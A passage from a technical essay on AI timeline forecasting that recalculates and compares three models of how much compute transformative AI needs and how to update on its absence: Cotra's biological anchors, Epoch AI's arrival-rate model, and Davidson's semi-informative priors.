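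The Lifetime Anchor's 5% is harder to reconstruct. Cotra wrote that the efficient-markets argument amounts to "almost a factor of ~2" against it. But a cut that removes 30% of a distribution raises the odds against that hypothesis by a factor of only 1/0.7, or about 1.4, relative to a hypothesis that loses nothing. A factor of 2 would require the cut to remove half, which is the share of the Lifetime distribution below 10^27 FLOP. She may have rounded generously, or included her broader objection that under this hypothesis investors were greatly undervaluing AI companies, but she did not say.

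The discrepancy has little effect on the result. The Lifetime Anchor would have needed a starting weight of about 7% to end at 5% after an update by a factor of 1.4, or 9.5% after an update by a factor of 2. Cotra gave no weights from before the update, so the 5% is best read as her overall opinion of the hypothesis, based partly on the absence of TAI.

The absence of a lesser achievement can also count as evidence, as with the Genome Anchor. Cotra considered a model with about a tenth of the computing power of a mouse brain that could learn a new video game as well as a human. Training an ordinary neural network to do this would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so it was unsurprising that nobody had done it. Under the Genome Anchor's assumptions, the model would need only 750 million parameters, one for each byte in a mouse's genome, and about an hour of experience per parameter. Training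 would then take 10^11 × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10^8, or about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which she priced at $2.25 million. Researchers had tried various ways to build models that pick up complex skills quickly, without success, and she took this as substantial evidence against the hypothesis.

The cut doesn't reflect any of that evidence. It removed less than 5% of the Genome distribution, because TAI itself would still have been far too expensive to build in 2020. Looking for a lesser capability that should take little compute under the hypothesis is a more sensitive test, but it depends on further assumptions, in this case about how large a model has to be to learn a game. Cotra allowed for the result only informally, in the 10% weight.

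Cotra did not estimate a distribution for the remaining 10%, which covers requirements higher than any of the six hypotheses suggests. She drew a dummy curve there so that the chart would add up to 100%. The curve's position doesn't affect her dates, because she assumed that TAI will not arrive this century if the requirement is this high.

The cut made little difference to the forecast as a whole. With the final weights as a rough guide, it removed 1.5% of the total through the Lifetime Anchor (30% of 5%), 2% through Short Horizon (10% of 20%) and at most a little over 3% through the others. Losing 3.5 to 7% from the low end moves the median to roughly the old 52nd or 53rd percentile. Cotra's estimate spans about 22 OOM, and each OOM near the middle holds around 5% of the probability, so the median requirement rises by well under one OOM. Her assumptions about prices, spending and algorithms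 imply progress of 0.4 OOM a year, which makes the delay two years at most. The cut therefore explains very little of why a median in the 2050s now looks too late.

The update matters more for the chance of TAI in the near term, which comes almost entirely from low compute requirements. In the narrower bell curve that stood in for the Lifetime Anchor, it lowers the probability that TAI needs less than 10^27 FLOP from 50% to 32%.

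### The earlier distribution with two peaks

In an earlier version of the model, the Lifetime Anchor had no factor of 1,000, so its requirement was one human lifetime of computation, about 10^24 FLOP. That is seven OOM below the median for Short Horizon, and the combined distribution before the cut had two distinct peaks. In the published version, the gap is four OOM and the distributions overlap more, so the combined distribution before the cut is much smoother, with a modest bump at the low end.

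The unadjusted anchor conflicts sharply with the absence of TAI. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* repeats Cotra's estimate that 10^24 FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019, which any large technology company could have paid. If a bell curve with a standard deviation of three OOM is centred on 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^27, the same cut removes 62% of the curve instead of 27%. The odds against the hypothesis then rise by a factor of 2.6 instead of 1.4.

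Raising the anchor had therefore removed much of the conflict before Cotra applied the cut. Forecasters who accept her rule for L but disagree about the factor of 1,000 will get different low-end probabilities and different weights for the Lifetime Anchor.

She multiplied the median by 1,000 partly because existing models need much more data than a person does. She gave nearly the same reason for setting the hypothesis's weight at only 5%, that models need many more examples than people to learn a task. Since the median already allows for this, it is a much weaker objection to the hypothesis, so 5% may be too low even for someone who accepts the rest of her argument.

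## A gradual update: Epoch AI's arrival-rate model

By 2023 the largest training run had reached about 10^25 FLOP, halfway along the line Cotra used to phase out the evidence. Epoch AI also phased out the evidence gradually, but it derived the weights from an assumed arrival rate instead of drawing the line by hand.

### Where the prior comes from

The requirement distribution comes from a method Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, which Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) developed in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. They start from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's error from its size and the amount of text it was trained on. The error falls as compute grows, but never below a floor, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The gap between the error and the floor determines how much output a judge must read to tell the model from a human expert. Halving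 the gap doubles the text needed. Barnett and Besiroglu reason that if a model can pass for a scientist over a long enough text, it is at least as competent as the scientist. Epoch AI put the required length at 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words; 80% interval), compared with about 5,600 in a typical paper. It also assumed that a human judge needs about 53 times as much text as a perfect one. Both estimates came from polls of its own staff.

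At the middle of these ranges, a model's text has to pass as human-written for about 21,000 tokens with a human judge, or 400 with a perfect one. The scaling law then gives a requirement of roughly 10^35 FLOP. Passing for ten times as many tokens would take about 6.5 OOM more compute, so moderate uncertainty about the judge leads to very large uncertainty about the requirement. A bell curve with a median of 10^35 FLOP and a standard deviation of seven OOM roughly approximates this prior. It puts about 8% of the probability below 10^25 FLOP, which developers had already reached.

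### An arrival rate in place of a threshold

Barnett and Besiroglu considered ruling out all compute requirements below 10^25 FLOP. They objected that the probability density would then jump from zero to a positive value at that point, whereas most people who saw 10^25 FLOP fall far short of transformative AI would also doubt that slightly more would be enough. They knew of no principled way to account for that doubt and offered the arrival-rate model as a substitute.

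A Poisson process describes events that happen at random at some average rate, such as calls reaching a switchboard. If the rate is λ per year, the probability of no event in t years is exp(−λt). Here the event is the arrival of TAI, and the rate depends on F, the compute of the largest run so far:

λ(F) = (F/T)^0.3.

T is the compute requirement, and its probabilities come from the prior. Epoch AI set the scale so that TAI should take one year to arrive, on average, when F equals T. The chance of arrival within that year is 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the rate by 10^0.3, which is almost exactly 2.

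This changes what the requirement means. A run far below T still has some chance of producing TAI, and a run above T can fail. If T is 10^30 FLOP, for example, a year at 10^25 FLOP has a 3% chance of success. This reasonably allows for luck in finding the right recipe. But the rest of Epoch AI's forecast still treats T as a threshold, so the update allows for a delay that the forecast leaves out.

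### Three spells without TAI

Epoch AI summarised the history of AI training as three spells: eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25. It gave no dates, but counting back from 2023 puts their starts in 2012, 2020 and 2022. The probability of getting through all three without TAI is the product of the separate probabilities:

L(T) = exp[−8 (10^17/T)^0.3 − 2 (10^23/T)^0.3 − (10^25/T)^0.3].

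Each term in the brackets is the average number of arrivals the model predicts for one spell. For T = 10^25 FLOP, these are 0.03, 0.50 and 1. They add up to 1.53, and exp(−1.53) is 0.22, so if 10^25 FLOP were the true requirement, there would have been a 22% chance of no TAI by 2023.

| T (FLOP) | 8 years at 10^17 | 2 years at 10^23 | 1 year at 10^25 | Total | Weight L(T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
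| 10^23 | 0.13 | 2.00 | 3.98 | 6.11 | 0.002 |
| 10^25 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 0.22 |
| 10^27 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| 10^30 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Epoch AI described the calculation in words, so the formula is a reconstruction. "Expecting" TAI in one year could also mean a 50% chance that it arrives within the year. In that case every total is multiplied by 0.69, and the weights become 0.01, 0.35, 0.77 and 0.97.

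The three spells are a crude history, in which the largest run stays at 10^17 FLOP for eight years and then jumps a millionfold. If runs grew at a steady rate over those years instead, the period would count about 15 times as much, and the weight at 10^25 FLOP would be 0.14 instead of 0.22. The compute figure for the last spell may also be too low, since Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that OpenAI's 2023 language model GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Changing only that figure would lower the weight from 0.22 to 0.17.

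Algorithmic progress has the opposite effect. T is defined for 2023 algorithms, but developers in the middle spell used older ones, so their failures are weaker evidence about T. If algorithms improved by 0.4 OOM a year over two years, 10^23 FLOP in that spell would be equivalent to about 10^22.2 FLOP in 2023. With this correction alone, the weight at 10^25 FLOP is 0.27.

The update removes about 12% of the probability from the bell curve that stands in for the prior, compared with 8% for a hard cut at 10^25 FLOP. The update also raises the median from 10^35 to 10^36 FLOP. Errors in the prior can easily matter more than the update. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers found that the published scaling law fitted its own data poorly. According to *Now THIS is forecasting*, a guide to the model by the research group Convergence Analysis, the corrected law lowers the median requirement from 10^36 to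 10^34 FLOP. That result comes from Barnett and Besiroglu's original calculation notebook, which differs somewhat from the interactive model.

The update has a much larger effect on a forecaster who starts with low requirements. When Convergence Analysis tried assumptions about the judge that made TAI easier to reach, the forecast moved only slightly earlier, because the model already included the fact that 10^25 FLOP had not been enough. Similarly, lowering the bell curve's median by ten OOM, to 10^25 FLOP, lowers the updated median by only about half as much, from 10^36 to between 10^30 and 10^31.

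Barnett and Besiroglu's final curve shows the chance that TAI would arrive within one year at each level of compute, averaged over the updated probabilities for T. Even if T were known to be exactly 10^27 FLOP, this chance would rise gradually, from 22% at 10^25 FLOP to 63% at 10^27 and 98% at 10^29. The final curve is therefore more spread out than the distribution for T. It also keeps some probability at levels that developers have already reached, because another year at those levels might produce TAI.

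### How the weights compare with Cotra's

Epoch AI's update looks much harsher than Cotra's. It more than halves her weight at 10^25 FLOP and removes a third of the probability at 10^27, where she saw no evidence. But Cotra was writing in 2020, before anyone had spent a year at 10^25 FLOP, so leaving out that year gives a fairer comparison of the two methods.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Arrival-rate model, all three spells | Arrival-rate model, first two spells | Cotra |
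|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 10^24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 10^25 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 10^26 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 10^27 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 10^30 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1 |

With only the first two spells, the weights are within 0.1 of Cotra's from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. Most of the difference over that range therefore comes from the additional evidence. The methods differ more at the ends. The arrival-rate model never gives a weight of exactly zero, and its weights approach 1 slowly.

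The different base years for algorithms complicate the comparison. At 0.4 OOM of algorithmic progress a year, a requirement of 10^25 FLOP with 2023 algorithms corresponds to about 10^26.2 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, where Cotra's weight is 0.8. The 0.22 should therefore be compared with 0.8, and the gap between the full update and hers is wider than it appears in the table. The weights from the first two spells are easier to compare with hers because the runs in the second spell used algorithms close to those of 2020.

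### What the exponent controls

The exponent determines how quickly the chance of success falls as runs get smaller than T. If it were zero, the size of a run would make no difference, so every T would get the same weight and the absence of TAI would provide no evidence about the requirement. If it were very large, runs below T would almost never succeed and runs above T would succeed almost at once, so the update would amount to cutting off the distribution below 10^25 FLOP.

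| Exponent | Effect of ten times the compute on the rate | L(10^23) | L(10^25) | L(10^27) | L(10^30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.26 times | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 0.002 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 10 times | 0.000 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The exponent determines how far above the frontier the update lowers probabilities, as well as how smooth the update is. Epoch AI therefore understated its effect in writing that it "merely determines the smoothing of the update". With an exponent of 1, the update barely changes the probability of a requirement of 10^27 FLOP, but with 0.1 it cuts the probability by 30% even at 10^35. A low exponent also gives small, old runs a lot of influence. At 0.1, the eight years at 10^17 FLOP count for more than the year at 10^25, while at 0.3 they count for about 3% as much.

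Barnett and Besiroglu called the exponent a free parameter, and neither they nor Epoch AI estimated it from data. A forecaster could choose it by asking how much a tenfold larger run would raise the chance of success in a given year. Anyone who thinks it would far more than double the chance should use a higher exponent and update less on requirements well above the frontier.

### Why the time at each level matters

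In the arrival-rate model, another year without transformative AI is further evidence even if the largest training run stays the same size, whereas under a hard cut only the size of the largest completed run matters. A second year at 10^25 FLOP would lower the weight for T = 10^25 from 0.22 to 0.08 and the weight for T = 10^27 from 0.68 to 0.53. Counting the extra year makes sense if developers spend it trying other kinds of training, or if earlier successes need time to show. With the exponent at 0.3, two years at one level count as much as one year at ten times the compute.

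However, the model counts years but not attempts. A year in which one company makes a single large run has the same effect as a year in which 20 companies make several each. The arrival rate at a given level of compute should probably rise as more groups can afford that much compute. It could also fall, since developers are likely to try the most promising recipes first.

The assumption of a constant rate works worst over long periods. If the largest run stayed at 10^25 FLOP for another century, the weight for T = 10^30 would drop from 0.95 to 0.04, even though nobody had trained anything within a factor of 10,000 of that size. A forecaster who thinks of the requirement as a threshold would rightly learn almost nothing about 10^30 FLOP from those years. The problem is small over the 11 years that Epoch AI used, because the model removes only 5% at 10^30.

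### The separate correction for an upper bound

Epoch AI also changed the distribution for a reason unrelated to TAI's absence. The Direct Approach estimates the compute needed to imitate human experts, which may be more than it takes to match their ability. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a program that plays Go very well without playing like a person. Developers might also find a way to automate scientific reasoning that takes less compute than training a model to copy human text. The method therefore gives a soft upper bound on the compute needed, which Epoch AI thought was unlikely to be more than a few OOM too high.

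In July 2023 Epoch AI added a correction that shrinks every distance from 10^25 FLOP to five-sevenths of its length. With x = log10(FLOP),

new x = 25 + (5/7)(x − 25).

A requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30, and one of 10^39 becomes 10^35. The median of the bell curve falls from 10^35 to about 10^32. This change is larger than the absence update and goes in the opposite direction. It would be equally justified if nobody had yet trained a large model, because it corrects what the method measures.

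The correction leaves the total probability below 10^25 FLOP unchanged, because it keeps that point fixed. It moves other values closer to 10^25, which raises the density just above that point by a factor of 7/5, or 40%. Values below 10^25 move up (10^18 becomes 10^20), which is odd for a correction meant to lower an overestimate, but the absence update gives those values almost no weight.

The order of the two adjustments makes some difference, and Epoch AI's description doesn't specify it. Suppose the Direct Approach gives 10^28 FLOP. The correction moves this value to about 10^27.1 in either order, but the value gets a weight of 0.82 if the absence update comes first and only 0.71 if the correction does. Applying the correction first is more logical, because a failed run is evidence about the compute that TAI really needs, which is what the corrected value estimates.

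### Adding a fourth spell

The model is easy to extend as training runs grow. Suppose another year passes without TAI, with the largest run now at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That year adds (5 × 10^26/T)^0.3 to the total in the exponent. For T = 10^27 FLOP, this term is 0.81, which raises the total from 0.39 to 1.20 and lowers the weight from 0.68 to 0.30.

Better algorithms would make the new run a stronger test. If the spell falls two years after 2023 and algorithms improve by 0.4 OOM a year, the run amounts to about 3 × 10^27 effective FLOP. The last column of the table uses this figure.

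| T (FLOP) | Three spells | Fourth spell at 5 × 10^26 | Fourth spell with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.002 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 10^25 | 0.22 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 10^27 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 10^30 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Without the algorithmic correction, the requirement that gets a weight of one half rises from about 1.4 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP. This 1.6 OOM increase nearly matches the largest run's growth of 1.7 OOM. The share of the bell curve that the update removes rises from 12% to 17%. If a forecaster applies the five-sevenths correction first, the share rises from 14% to 22%, because more of the probability then lies close to the frontier.

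## Counting increases in compute as failed trials

Unlike Epoch AI's arrival-rate model, Davidson's method doesn't need an initial estimate of the compute requirement. He starts with a rough guess at the chance that a single trial, such as a 1% increase in the size of the largest training run, produces AGI, and lowers that estimate after every failure. The chance of AGI per order of magnitude of compute therefore falls as training runs grow without producing AGI, whereas cutting off the part of a distribution that has been ruled out and rescaling the rest can raise that chance.

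### Laplace's rule of succession

The method generalises a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it rose on each of the past N days. Laplace assumed that every day has the same unknown probability of a sunrise, and that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the outset. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if the observer had seen one extra sunrise and one extra failure before the first real day. Using the share of past successes instead would give 100%, which is far too high after three days.

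For AGI, the simplest trial is a year of research. The field conventionally dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2020 there had been 64 failed trials. Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years to 2036. According to Open Philanthropy's notes to the report, Davidson chose 2036 so that his numbers could be compared with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of a more than 10% chance of TAI within 20 years.

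Davidson rejected the 20% because the same rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. People could have known in 1956 that ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. Since the rule starts out too optimistic, it is still too optimistic after 64 failures. Its early predictions also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of AGI within ten years rises from 91% to 99%.

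### The four inputs

Davidson's solution was to let the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes. One is the first-trial probability, p, the chance that the very first trial succeeds. Another is the number of virtual successes, s, which controls how strongly failures count. The regime start-time is the point from which failures count at all, and the trial definition states what a single trial is. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

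1/(1/p + n/s).

Laplace's rule sets the first-trial probability, p, to 1/2 and the number of virtual successes, s, to 1. If p is 1/100, a hundred failures reduce the chance of success on the next trial to 1/200 when s = 1, to 1/110 when s = 10, and to 1/1100 when s = 0.1. Davidson found the last two results unreasonable. If the chance really were 1/100 a year, a century without success would be somewhat surprising (about 37% likely), but it would not justify a drastic cut in the estimate. He preferred values of s between 0.5 and 1 and mostly used 1, which also makes p easy to interpret, because a first-trial probability of 1/N then gives even odds of success within N − 1 trials.

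He chose p for calendar years by looking at other kinds of achievement. His 11 examples of successful scientific and engineering efforts took a median of 75 years. Because that list leaves out failures, he suggested a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of research, which corresponds to p = 1/300. Technologies that transformed work and society have been rare enough to suggest a value below 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in each further year, though he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and called all these arguments fairly weak. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the report, gives his first-trial probability as 4%, but that is his result for the whole period to 2036.

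With these values, the 64 failed years make surprisingly little difference:

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI from 2020 to 2036, ignoring past failures | After counting 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 15% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take centuries has hardly any reason to change their mind after 64 years. A very low forecast therefore has to come from the prior, and Davidson warned against defending one by arguing that researchers have tried for a long time and failed.

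The failures affect optimists' forecasts more, because they limit how high a forecast can go. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI in the next 16 years cannot exceed 16/(64 + 16), or 20%, however high p is.

### From trials to orders of magnitude

Davidson defined a compute trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. He would ideally have counted all the compute used in AI research, but that is harder to measure. He used percentages because his uncertainty about the compute required spanned many orders of magnitude. If each trial were a fixed number of extra FLOP, nearly all the probability would fall within one or two orders of magnitude, according to the notes in Open Philanthropy's report.

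A simple model of research supports the same choice. Let C be the compute of the largest run and A the level of AI technology, and suppose that

dA/dt = δ (dC/dt) A^φ,

where δ is a constant and φ, which is below 1, measures how much existing technology helps further progress. Solving this gives A = kC^m, where k is another constant and m = 1/(1 − φ). Each 1% increase in compute then improves the technology by the same percentage. If every such improvement has the same unknown chance of leading to AGI, so does every 1% increase in compute.

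There are about 231 such increases in one OOM. The size of the trial drops out of the result, so it is easier to work in OOM from the beginning. With one virtual success, the chance of getting through n trials without AGI is β/(β + n), where β = 1/p − 1. This equals one half when n = β, so β is the median number of trials. Let c be the distance in OOM from the start of the count to the median, and x the distance from the start to the frontier. Dividing everything by 231 gives the survival probability and the hazard rate per OOM:

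S(x) = c/(c + x),

hazard = 1/(c + x).

The hazard falls with every failure, because each one is further evidence that AGI is hard. After x OOM of failure, the chance of AGI over the next g OOM is g/(c + x + g). The median is then another c + x OOM ahead of the frontier, so it moves up by two OOM for every OOM the frontier advances.

### Two starting points from biology

To get numbers, a forecaster has to choose the start and the median. Davidson took both from biology in what he called the evolutionary anchor. He started the count at 10^21 FLOP, the computation a human brain performs in two weeks. He reasoned that developers would have to run a brain-sized system for at least that long to find its faults. He put the median at 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's estimate for evolution, so c is 20.

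For the frontier he took GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and cost around $4.6 million. That is 2.5 OOM above the start. He assumed that the price of compute would fall by two OOM by 2036 and that the most expensive run would then cost either $100 million or $100 billion. Together these give growth of 3.3 or 6.3 OOM. The formula gives

3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3) = 13%,

6.3/(20 + 2.5 + 6.3) = 22%,

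which match his reported results.

Davidson's lifetime anchor puts the median at only 10^24 FLOP, which is Cotra's lifetime figure without her factor of 1,000. The chances of AGI by 2036 are lower with this anchor, at 8.9% and 16%, even though its median should make AGI look much closer. This is because Davidson started the count in 1956, with the compute that one dollar would buy. He estimated that the price of compute fell by 11 OOM between 1956 and 2020, so on GPT-3's figures a dollar bought about 10^5.8 FLOP in 1956. The median is 18.2 OOM above that starting point, and the frontier had already covered 17.7 of those OOM by 2020.

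The lifetime anchor therefore gave AGI about a 49% chance of arriving by 2020, compared with 11% for the evolutionary anchor. The lifetime anchor's hazard rate began slightly higher, at 5.5% per order of magnitude compared with 5%. By 2020 the failed trials had reduced it to 2.8%, while the evolutionary anchor's rate had fallen only to 4.4%. The simple formula gives the lifetime anchor probabilities of 8.5% and 15% by 2036, close to those Davidson reported.

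The result depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. If a forecaster keeps the median at 10^24 FLOP but uses a bell curve with a standard deviation of three OOM, and cuts off the part below GPT-3's compute, the chance of AGI within the next 3.3 OOM is about 69%, instead of 8.5%. A forecaster who uses the bell curve believes the requirement is probably near 10^24 FLOP, so if it is not below the frontier, it is probably just above it. In the lifetime anchor, the median only sets the chance per trial, and a long run of failures shows that this chance was set too high.

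### Why the start of the count matters

A late start-time removes most of the update, because the failures before it no longer count. Davidson estimated that it raises the evolutionary anchor's chance of AGI by 2036 from about 12% to about 17%, averaged over the two levels of spending. The effect would be larger for the lifetime anchor. If its count also began at 10^21 FLOP, the median would be three OOM above the start, and the formula would give 38% and 54% by 2036 for the two levels of spending. Neither of Davidson's two models combines the lifetime anchor with a late start.

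A late start is defensible because most runs before 2020 used far less compute than a brain does in two weeks, so their failure is weak evidence about larger scales. But the exact starting point, which Cotra's distributions don't require, is hard to justify because a logarithmic scale has no natural zero. Starting the 1956 count at $1,000 instead of $1 would remove three OOM of failed trials and raise the lifetime anchor's lower result from 8.5% to about 10%.

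The start date matters less when trials are calendar years. With p = 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Counting every year from 5000 BC lowers the chance to 0.22%, but this treats a Bronze Age year as just as good an opportunity to build AGI as a 20th-century year. When Davidson weighted the years by the pace of technological progress, the millennia before 1956 amounted to only 139 modern years, and the chance rose to 3.1%.

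### A spread with an upper limit

The falling hazard suits someone with no idea how much compute would certainly be enough, but it works badly for someone with an upper limit in mind. Davidson gave the example of a forecaster who is sure that AGI needs at least 10^20 FLOP and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10^40. Setting c/(c + 20) to 10% gives c = 2.2, so the median has to be at about 10^22 FLOP, only about two orders of magnitude above the minimum. The distribution's upper tail is so long that leaving only 10% above 10^40 FLOP requires putting most of the probability near the minimum.

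For such forecasters he recommended a log-uniform distribution, which gives each OOM within a range the same probability. His version spreads 80% evenly between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP, or 4% per OOM, and leaves 20% for higher requirements. While the frontier is inside the range,

S(x) = 1 − 0.04x,

hazard = 0.04/(1 − 0.04x) = 1/(25 − x).

Here the hazard rises with each failure, as in the invented example from the background section.

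| OOM above 10^21 FLOP without AGI | Hazard per OOM, evolutionary anchor | Hazard per OOM, log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 2.5 (GPT-3) | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 18 | 2.6% | 14.3% |

The two hazards were almost equal in 2020 by coincidence, so evidence up to then could hardly separate the models, but the hazards diverge after that. For compute growth of 3.3 and 6.3 orders of magnitude by 2036, the log-uniform formula gives probabilities of about 15% and 28%, and Davidson reported 15% and 29%.

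Whether failure at one order of magnitude of compute should make the next look more or less promising therefore depends on how firmly the forecaster believes in the upper limit on the compute needed. Cotra gave a 90% probability that the compute in her Evolution Anchor, or less, would be enough. Her views are therefore much closer to the log-uniform model than to the evolutionary anchor, which puts half of its probability above 10^41 FLOP from the outset.

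### Compute and researchers

Davidson also estimated the chance per compute trial without using biology, by comparing compute with human research. He defined another kind of trial, a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. The number of researchers in American research and development grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, while the number of AI papers had recently grown by about 11% a year. Because AI research was growing unusually fast, it had more trials each year than a typical field, which raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

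He then asked how many doublings of compute are worth one doubling of total research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about 5.5 halvings, and total research roughly doubled over the same period. If five doublings of compute are worth one doubling of research, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% for $100 million and 13% for $100 billion. In the formula, these results correspond to a median of about 10^33 FLOP, which is far above the lifetime anchor's median and close to the log-uniform model's.

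| Model | Start of count (FLOP) | Median before any failures (FLOP) | By 2036, $100 million run | By 2036, $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research comparison | 10^5.8 | about 10^33 | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime anchor | 10^5.8 | 10^24 | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 10^21 | 10^41 | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 10^21 | 10^33.5 | 15% | 29% |

The ratio is a weak point. The results are 13% and 22% if one doubling of compute is worth as much as one doubling of research, but 4.4% and 8.1% if it takes ten doublings of compute to match one of research. A single image benchmark is thin evidence for choosing between these ratios, and Davidson acknowledged that it leaves out other contributions of research, such as new kinds of model.

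He averaged across the four models and the two spending levels to get a central estimate of 15% for compute trials. The two spending levels depend on the question itself, since he thought a developer would pay $100 billion only if cheaper runs had already proved profitable.

These models also include only physical compute. On Cotra's assumptions, better algorithms would add another 1.6 to 2.4 OOM of effective compute over the 16 years. Including this gain would raise the evolutionary anchor's lower result from 13% to between 18% and 20%. Davidson's overall estimate already covers some algorithmic progress through the researcher trials, so a forecaster who adds that progress here should give those trials less weight.

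### Reweighting the models

As with Cotra's anchors, a forecaster who uses several of these models must also update the weights on them. Davidson does this with a hyperprior, a probability distribution over models. The update multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to no AGI by 2020.

In his tests, he split the weight equally between some other model and calendar-year trials with p = 1/300, which implied an 18% chance of AGI by 2020. The chances of AGI by 2020 in the table come from the survival formula. The other figures are his and assume a $100 billion run.

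| Second model | Chance it gave to AGI by 2020 | Its weight after the update | Combined chance by 2036, weights fixed | Combined chance by 2036, weights updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary anchor | 11% | 55% | 13% | 14% |
| Research comparison, ratio 5 | 39% | 43% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| Lifetime anchor | 49% | 38% | 10% | 8.6% |
| Research comparison, ratio 1 | 76% | 23% | 13% | 8.3% |

The model that gave transformative AI the highest probability of having arrived by now loses more than half its weight. The evolutionary anchor gains a little because its trials start late, so hardly any have failed. The update therefore shifts weight towards models that have had little chance to be wrong. This is correct by Bayes' rule, but it doesn't show whether their later predictions are any good.

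Davidson initially thought that updating the weights was optional, but changed his mind after working through an example. Alex gives equal weight to the theory that each press of a red button has a 50% chance of making a sound and the theory that the button never makes one. Three silent presses must then have at least a 50% chance, because the second theory has half the weight and guarantees them. But if Alex keeps the weights equal after each silent press, he always gives the next press a 25% chance of a sound, which implies that three silent presses have only a 0.75^3, or 42%, chance. Because these probabilities contradict each other, someone could offer him a set of bets on which he would be certain to lose money overall.

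### The overall estimate

Davidson's final figure combines all three kinds of trial with some weight on AGI being impossible. He gave low and high versions to show how much reasonable choices could change it.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
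| Weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on a late start | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Most expensive run by 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The table shows the weights from before the update on AGI's absence. He set them by intuition and gave half of the central weight on compute to the evolutionary anchor. The log-uniform model, which gave the highest chances, is not in the central mix.

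The 8% estimate deliberately excludes evidence about what AI systems can do. Davidson saw this as a reason to distrust the near-term part of the forecast, because in 2021 it seemed clear that AGI was more than a few years away. He therefore also calculated the chance of AGI by 2036 assuming that it would not arrive by 2025, which lowered the result to 4.6%. That assumption proved correct, but the 4.6% still depends on his 2021 forecasts of compute and research. A forecaster today would need to replace those forecasts with data on what developers actually trained, and would also have much better evidence about capabilities, which the framework excludes.

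### Whether research is a series of trials

The framework assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that a failure doesn't affect the next trial. But in research, later systems build on earlier ones, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the approach useless, arguing that AGI has no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability.

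Davidson agreed that the assumption is unrealistic and gave three replies. One is that a forecaster can start the count later, for instance in 1966, to skip the years when success was impossible. This is crude, since the chance of success would have risen gradually rather than in one jump.

His second reply was a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each of unknown difficulty. The yearly chance of AGI is then very low at first, rises for some decades and slowly declines. He kept the chance of success in the first century at 25%, which makes the chance of AGI by 2036 4.2% with one achievement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. A version in which the achievements must happen in order behaves similarly, and after about 50 years its yearly chance is within a factor of two of the original's.

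These results assume that the forecaster knows only that at least one step remains, which could be the last. In an appendix, Davidson took Laplace's 50% first-trial probability and supposed that the forecaster knows how many independent problems have resisted solution since 1956. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20% with one such problem, 4% with two, and 0.8% with three. The chance falls that fast only if the problems are unrelated, and progress on one AI problem has often helped with others. Even so, a forecaster who can name two or three missing abilities has a good reason to go well below 8%.

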